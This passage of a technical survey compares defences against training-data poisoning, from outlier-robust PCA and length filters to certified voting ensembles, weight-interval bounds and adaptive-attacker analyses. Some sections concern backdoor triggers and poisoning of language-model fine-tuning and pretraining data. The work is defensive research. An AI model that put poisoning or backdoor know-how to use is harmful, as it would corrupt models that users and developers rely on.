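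Jia and Vijayaraghavan give an algorithm that detects the presence of a hidden subspace of fixed small dimension when the other points are well spread, even after an adversary moves every point by a constant fraction of its length. Up to a constant factor, no method can tolerate more noise in their setting, even with unlimited computing time. Subspace problems are therefore not always extremely sensitive to noise, but this result requires the other points to be well spread, which an attacker could prevent by planting points along a line.

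### Deleting points to improve a low-rank fit

*Low Rank Approximation in the Presence of Outliers* (Bhaskara and Kumar, 2018) studies a formulation that copes better with noise. The task is to delete at most m points and choose a k-dimensional subspace that minimizes the sum of squared distances from the remaining points to the subspace. Let F be this minimum. If an adversary replaced at most m points, we could delete exactly those, so F is no larger than the error of the best k-dimensional subspace for the original clean data.

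Their simpler algorithm repeatedly chooses between deleting points and enlarging the subspace. Let μ be the current sum of squared distances. If the m farthest points contribute at least half of the excess μ − F, the algorithm deletes them. Otherwise it computes a new subspace with k more dimensions. (It does not know F, but it can try a series of guesses.)

Either choice at least halves the excess. This is obvious for a deletion. For an enlargement, we bound the error of the span of the current subspace and the best k-dimensional one. The points that the best solution keeps contribute at most F to this error, and the m points it deletes contribute less than half of the excess, because even the m farthest points contribute less than that. The new subspace is the best of its dimension, so its error is no larger.

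The algorithm needs at most log₂(Λ/η) steps to bring the error within (1 + η)F, where Λ is the total squared length of all the points divided by F. If the best subspace leaves 1% of the total outside and η is 0.1, the bound is about ten steps. The result then has at most 10k dimensions and 10m deletions, and usually fewer of each, because each step adds either dimensions or deletions, not both. An attacker can increase Λ with very long points, but a millionfold increase adds only about 20 steps.

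Their main algorithm uses random samples and deletes far fewer points:

1. Draw a random sample of points, each with equal probability, and find the points closest to the span of the sample.
2. Try many samples and keep the one whose closest points have the smallest total squared distance. Mark those points as covered.
3. Repeat with the uncovered points until only about (1 + δ)m are left, and delete those.
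4. Return the span of all the samples kept.

The noiseless case shows why this works. Among any s + 1 points in a k-dimensional subspace, at most k lie outside the span of the others. So the span of s randomly sampled clean points misses, on average, at most a fraction k/(s + 1) of the remaining clean points. With s = 4k, that is less than a quarter. Planted points in the sample add unwanted dimensions to the span, but they don't remove any clean points from it. Their length doesn't matter because points are sampled without regard to length.

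The corresponding lemma for noisy data is weaker. When the data has no outliers, a random sample of 4k points has at least a one in eight chance of spanning a subspace that is close to an eighth of all points. Here, "close" means that a point's squared distance to the subspace is at most twice the average squared distance to the best k-dimensional subspace. Repeated sampling makes this outcome likely.

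The final guarantee relaxes both the dimension and the number of deletions. The algorithm deletes at most (1 + δ)m points, and the total squared distance of the others is at most (1 + η)F. The subspace is the span of at most

O((k/η⁶)(log(n/m) + 1/δ))

data points. For k = 10, n = 10,000, m = 100 and δ = 1, this is 56 dimensions if η and the constants are set to one. The constants in the proof are much worse. Even for an error within a factor of 3, they give about 68,000 dimensions, more than the number of points. The simpler algorithm, whose constants are explicit and small, has the more useful guarantee in this example.

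This work also qualifies the claim of Gao and colleagues to be first, because it gave a worst-case guarantee for subspace recovery seven years earlier. When the best solution has no error, Bhaskara and Kumar's algorithm deletes at most (1 + δ)m points and returns a subspace that contains all the others exactly, for arbitrary data. However, this guarantee is useful only when k log(n/m) is well below d. If the hidden subspace has 200 of 1,000 dimensions and m is 1% of n, the formula gives more than 1,000 dimensions even with all constants set to one. The result of Gao and colleagues covers subspaces this large.

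Noise has a milder effect here because it raises F, and the permitted error grows in proportion to F. But a sum of squares does not measure how many points lie close to the subspace, and the deleted clean points may be exactly the ones that varied in some rare direction.

### Why both requirements have to give way

For clustering with outliers, algorithms can come within a constant factor of the best solution without using extra clusters or deleting extra points. Bhaskara and Kumar show that a similar guarantee is unlikely for PCA. They use the same construction from graph edges, in cases where the best subspace has zero error, so any algorithm with a multiplicative error bound would have to find a subspace that contains all the remaining points exactly.

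If the algorithm may delete only m points, the dimension must grow from k to at least k times a power of n, assuming a conjecture about the related problem of finding the smallest set of vertices in a graph with at least r edges inside it. Even if slightly more deletions are allowed, the small-set expansion conjecture implies that for every constant C, there is some δ > 0 for which it is infeasible to find a subspace of dimension Ck with at most (1 + δ)m deletions.

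Almost all points in these examples are outliers, which would be unusual for a poisoned training set. Adding many copies of a single vector perpendicular to all the others reduces the outliers to a small share of the data. This raises the dimension of the best subspace by one and leaves the problem as hard as before. Most of the variance then lies along the added vector, which ordinary PCA finds easily. The hardness concerns the small remaining variance, so it does not contradict the guarantees on captured variance for points of limited length.

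### Filtering by length

A much simpler method is possible if planted points are longer than clean ones. Tiruvan (2025), in *Robust Randomized Low-Rank Approximation with Row-Wise Outlier Detection*, treats each row of a matrix as a point. The method projects the rows onto random directions to save time, computes their lengths, and removes every row longer than

median + 3 × 1.4826 × (median distance of the lengths from their median).

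For Gaussian lengths, this is three standard deviations above the mean. The method then computes an ordinary low-rank approximation of the remaining rows. An attacker who controls fewer than half the rows can't move the medians arbitrarily far.

The theorem assumes that every planted row is sufficiently longer than the longest clean row. An attacker can violate this assumption, and Tiruvan acknowledges that the filter may fail if planted rows are about as long as clean ones. The first section's example in 10,000 dimensions shows how harmful such rows can be.

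The filter can miss planted rows even when they are clearly longer than the clean ones. In simulations with 1,000 rows and 500 columns, it found nearly all planted rows when they made up at most 20% of the data and exceeded the longest clean row by ten times its length. When they made up 30% or 40% of the data and exceeded the longest clean row by five times its length, they raised the threshold so much that the filter missed many of them.

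The filter's reported accuracy is also inconsistent. With 20% planted rows and the larger gap, one comparison gives a relative error of 0.006 for the filter and 0.15 for Outlier Pursuit. In another test with the same share, gap and threshold, the filter's error is 0.091 despite a more precise projection. The random projection also would not have saved any computation in these simulations, since the paper's formula requires about 7,800 directions and the data have only 500 columns.

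Tiruvan also tested the method on photographs of faces, after replacing a square block with zeros in 20% of the images. The relative error on the unaltered images was 0.127, compared with 0.126 for ordinary PCA. Setting pixels to zero makes an image vector shorter, so a filter that removes only long rows is no more likely to remove an image after it has been altered.

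## What a guarantee on principal components does for the trained model

The guarantees so far concern a direction, a subspace or a variance. A defender usually wants a model whose predictions the attacker does not control, and correct principal components do not ensure that. Other methods directly bound the effect of poisoned data on the model, and several assume nothing about the distribution of the clean data.

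### Correct components and a poisoned model

Suppose 10,000 clean points lie in a plane in a high-dimensional space. Their coordinates in the plane are Gaussian, with variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. A point's label is positive if its first coordinate is positive. The adversary replaces 100 randomly chosen points (1%) with copies of the point (4, 0), labelled negative. The variance rises to 4.12 along the first axis and falls to 0.99 along the second. PCA still finds the plane exactly, and its first component is correct up to sampling error.

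If the model gives each input the majority label of its 101 nearest training points, every input within about 0.4 of (4, 0) gets the wrong label, because the planted points outnumber the clean ones nearby. A variance filter would not remove the planted points, because the variance has risen by only 3%, less than the 4.6% error that the sub-Gaussian theorem allows at this ε with its constant set to one. About 450 clean points also lie farther out along the first axis than the planted ones.

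Planted points outside the clean subspace can also go undetected. In the earlier example, where the variance is 50 along one coordinate and 1 along the others, 1% of the points can lie up to 70 standard deviations out along a low-variance coordinate before PCA's first component changes. A model can easily learn to respond to such a large feature.

A defender can remove this feature by projecting every input onto the recovered subspace, in training and in use. The model then cannot respond to anything perpendicular to the subspace, which is a benefit of a PCA guarantee. However, the projection does not protect against the points at (4, 0), and it can also remove information the model needs. Suppose two coordinates have variances 50 and 1, and the label depends only on the second. The first component then captures 98% of the variance but no information about the label.

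Filtering can also remove useful data. The proof for the 2020 filter of Jambulapati and colleagues allows the clean points to lose almost as much weight as the outliers started with. With 10,000 points and ε = 1%, that could be nearly 100 clean points. If the data contain only 50 pictures of a rare animal, the filter could remove all of them and the theorem would still hold. The principal components would hardly change, but the model would be trained without any pictures of that animal.

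### Voting over separate models

Instead of cleaning the data, a defender can limit how much any training point influences the prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this in three steps:

1. Assign each training point to one of k parts, using a fixed function of the point itself. For images, they use the sum of the pixel values, modulo k.
2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed random seed and the points in sorted order.
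3. Return the label with the most votes.

Adding or removing a training point changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Each point's assignment to a part must depend only on the point itself, because otherwise one insertion could move many other points to different parts.

Suppose 61 of 100 models vote for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 9 for other labels. The margin is 31 votes, and each model that switches from "cat" to "dog" reduces it by two. After 15 switches "cat" still wins by 46 to 45, but a 16th reverses the result. The prediction therefore tolerates any 15 changes to the training set. In general, a margin of m votes tolerates just under m/2 changes.

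Replacing a point counts as two changes, because the old and new points may belong to different parts. Under strong contamination, 15 changes therefore cover only seven replacements, or 0.014% of a training set of 50,000 points.

The defender can compute this guarantee without any clean data. If the models trained on the poisoned data have a margin that tolerates 15 changes, and the adversary made at most 15, then models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. This holds for every clean data set, so the guarantee requires no assumptions about the clean data, although its goal differs from PCA's. It does not show that the answer is right. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoor triggers that work only when the training data is poisoned.

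Levine and Feizi certified the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 changes to the training set on MNIST (about 0.8% of the training images), but only nine on CIFAR-10 (about 0.018%). If the attacker can change only labels, the numbers rise to over 600 on MNIST and over 300 on CIFAR-10, because every model can then learn from all the images without their labels.

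The low number for CIFAR-10 may reflect a general limit. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples for an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. With that many, a random sample of n examples contains about one poisoned example. If a task needs 5,000 examples and the training set has 50,000, the limit is about ten poisoned examples, ignoring constants. They prove the conjecture for several simple problems, including classifying Gaussian data. If the conjecture is true, voting is optimal up to a constant factor, and learners that need fewer examples would make it more robust. In their experiments, better data augmentation doubled the certified robustness on CIFAR-10.

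Dividing the data also makes each model less accurate. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), the accuracy of plain voting on one graph data set fell to just over 20% when the data was divided into 100 parts. Training the models further on labels they supplied generally restored accuracy to between 70% and 80%.

Fewer parts may be enough if the defender knows how hard it is to change each vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) computes how many labels an attacker must flip to change each model's vote, then finds the fewest flips that would change the overall result. On CIFAR-10, the median number of label flips tolerated was up to 26.5% higher with ten parts than with 1,000 parts and the standard count. The main result covers only label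 flips, and the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

Voting can be combined with spectral filtering without affecting the certificate if the filter is deterministic and runs separately on each part of the data, because one changed point still affects only one vote. If the filter runs on the whole data set first, one changed point could alter which points it removes from every part, so the vote count no longer gives a valid certificate.

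### Voting on generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies voting to language models, which produce text one token at a time. It distinguishes stability, meaning the attacker cannot change the output, from validity, meaning the attacker cannot force a particular harmful output. Suppose 101 models vote on the next word, and three words receive 40, 35 and 26 votes. An attacker can change the winner by switching three votes, but must switch 26 to make a fourth word win, because that word has to overtake all three.

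The largest test used 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on a separate part of a set of 50,000 examples of calls to software tools. For the median test case, an attacker would need to change at least 249 examples (0.5%) to force a different valid tool call. The models together chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, while one model took 0.3 seconds.

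The highest possible result with 500 models is about 250, so nearly all of them must have agreed in the median case. The models all started from the same pretrained model, so poison in its pretraining data, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, could change every vote at once, and the certificate does not cover this.

The guarantees were weaker for models of one to four billion parameters trained on human preferences, with the training data split into 20 parts. Against nine changes to that data, plain voting certified the first token for 10% to 46% of prompts. Adding a run-off between the leading candidates raised this to between 42% and 62%. Voting did better against an actual attack, cutting the highest success rate from 49% to 6%, although the attack poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than 20 votes can certify against.

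### Random subsets and noise

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each model on a random subset of the data and add noise to the examples. The attacker can change a limited number of training examples, each by a limited amount, but cannot add or remove any. The attacker can also put a trigger of limited size in the test input.

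An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions with densities p and q, and a convex function f with f(1) = 0, it is the average of f(p/q) under q. If the attack barely changes the distribution of the noisy subsets, it cannot change the vote shares by much.

For example, suppose each model is trained on 100 randomly drawn examples and the attacker has changed 0.1% of the training set. About 9.5% of the subsets then contain a changed example, so without noise the attack can shift each vote share by at most 9.5 percentage points, and a lead of more than 19 points is safe. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 to each coordinate, and the attacker can move each example by a distance of at most 1, the largest shift falls to 6.6 points and a lead of just over 13 points is enough. This calculation uses total variation, one of the simplest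 f-divergences, and others can give tighter bounds.

The experiments used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the prediction is correct and no permitted attack can change it. In distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, it stayed above 45% with 2% of the training images poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise without drawing subsets gave no useful certificates when more than 0.5% were poisoned. These figures assume that the attacker moves each image, including the test image, by a distance of at most 1. In a related test without triggers on the full MNIST data, most of the benefit of limiting the distance was gone when the limit was 2.

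### Bounding the weights that training can reach

Voting requires many models, but other methods can certify a single training run. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that keeps an interval for every weight of the network, wide enough to contain every value the weight could have under any permitted attack. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends this method.

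Each weight's interval starts as a single number. At every training step, the method bounds each example's gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then calculates how far the attacker could push the average gradient and widens the intervals accordingly. After training, the method certifies a prediction if no choice of weights within the intervals would change it.

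If the attacker can replace examples with anything, the training procedure has to clip each example's gradient so that every entry lies between −κ and κ. Replacing n of the b examples in a batch then changes each entry of the average gradient by at most 2nκ/b. With b = 10,000, n = 100 and κ = 0.1, this is 0.002. As with PCA on points of limited length, each replacement has a limited effect on an average. But training has many steps, and once the weights are uncertain, the gradients of the clean examples are too, so the intervals can grow quickly.

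The method treats each weight separately, as if the attacker could choose different examples to corrupt for each one. This keeps the calculation fast but makes the intervals wider than necessary. In a test with 128 points, ten weights and one flipped label, the interval widths added up to 340 and took about two seconds to compute. An exact optimisation of the whole training run reduced the total to 15 but took almost an hour. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) develops exact certification further and demonstrates it on small linear models.

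The fast version typically less than doubles the training time. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a small network on retinal scans, half of which belonged to a new class. Certified accuracy stayed above the accuracy of the original network until the attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 6,000 scans in a batch. Accuracy was harder to certify against backdoors. Even with no poisoned training data, allowing the attacker to change each pixel of the test image by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy to below 50%.

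On MNIST with flipped labels, voting always gave stronger certificates, but it took 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while the interval method took a few seconds. Sosnin and colleagues first used ordinary PCA to reduce the images to 32 dimensions, which was sound because the attacker could change only the labels. If the attacker could also change the images, the projection would depend on the poisoned images, and the certificate would have to account for that.

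All these interval certificates assume fixed initial weights, data order and training settings. They assume nothing about the distribution of the clean data.

### An attacker who watches the training

Some models keep learning from new data while in use. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees such a model after every update and chooses the next poisoned point in response. At each step, the attacker supplies the new point with probability ε.

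Let θ be the current parameters, θ′ the parameters after the next update and ℓ(θ) the loss. For any suitable function h of the parameters, the long-run average loss is at most the largest value of

E[h(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − h(θ)

over all parameters and all points the attacker may choose. When this expression is averaged over many steps, the h terms cancel and only the average loss remains. An average cannot exceed the largest value. The method searches for a quadratic h that makes the bound as low as possible.

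Bose and colleagues computed bounds on the loss of linear classifiers, not on the number of wrong predictions, for three image data sets with ε between 1% and 5%. These bounds require far more knowledge of the clean data than most robust PCA theorems do. The certificate for estimating a mean requires the exact mean and covariance of a Gaussian clean distribution, and the one for classification requires the clean points themselves. To choose training settings without this information, Bose and colleagues use related tasks, such as other pairs of digits, but a certificate computed for those tasks does not automatically hold for the new one.

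### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Corrupted share | Cost or scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PCA for known families | A direction with nearly maximal clean variance | Tail bound or stability, upper bound on ε | Small constant, with error that grows with ε | About nd/ε² for the fast filter |
| PCA on points of limited length | Loss of at most 2εR² | Upper bound on ε, length limit | Depends on the eigenvalues | One ordinary PCA |
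| Voting (Levine and Feizi) | Same prediction as with clean data | Upper bound on the number of changes | 0.018% on CIFAR-10, 0.8% on MNIST, for half of test images | Up to thousands of small models |
| Voting on text (Ghitu and Wicker) | No change, or no specified harmful output | The attacker changes only fine-tuning data | 0.5% in the median tool-calling case | 500 models with one billion parameters |
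| Subsets and noise (Rose and Oprea) | Same prediction, with high confidence | Limited change to each example, no additions or removals | 2% for two digits | 1,000 to 10,000 small models |
| Weight intervals (Sosnin and colleagues) | Bounds on predictions or error | Fixed training procedure, clipping for arbitrary replacements | About 10% of labels per batch when fine-tuning one layer | Usually less than twice normal training |
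| Adaptive poisoning (Bose and colleagues) | Bound on average loss | Known clean data, limited poisoned points | 1% to 5% | Linear models |

The shares of corrupted data that PCA theorems and voting can tolerate are not directly comparable, because the attackers and the guarantees differ. A PCA theorem can tolerate a larger share partly because it allows the answer to get slightly worse, while voting has to keep a particular prediction exactly the same.

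PCA is much easier to scale than the output certificates described here because it needs only a list of vectors. A defender can apply it to representations from a model of any size, but the result guarantees nothing about that model's behaviour. None of the output certificates has been shown for a model of current frontier size. The largest certified models have four billion parameters, and their certificates cover only the preference data.

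Voting would be hard to use for pretraining. To tolerate the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues added, a prediction would need a margin of 501 votes and therefore at least 501 models. If 501 models split the 260 billion tokens of their largest training set equally, each would train on about 520 million, and every answer would require running all 501 models.
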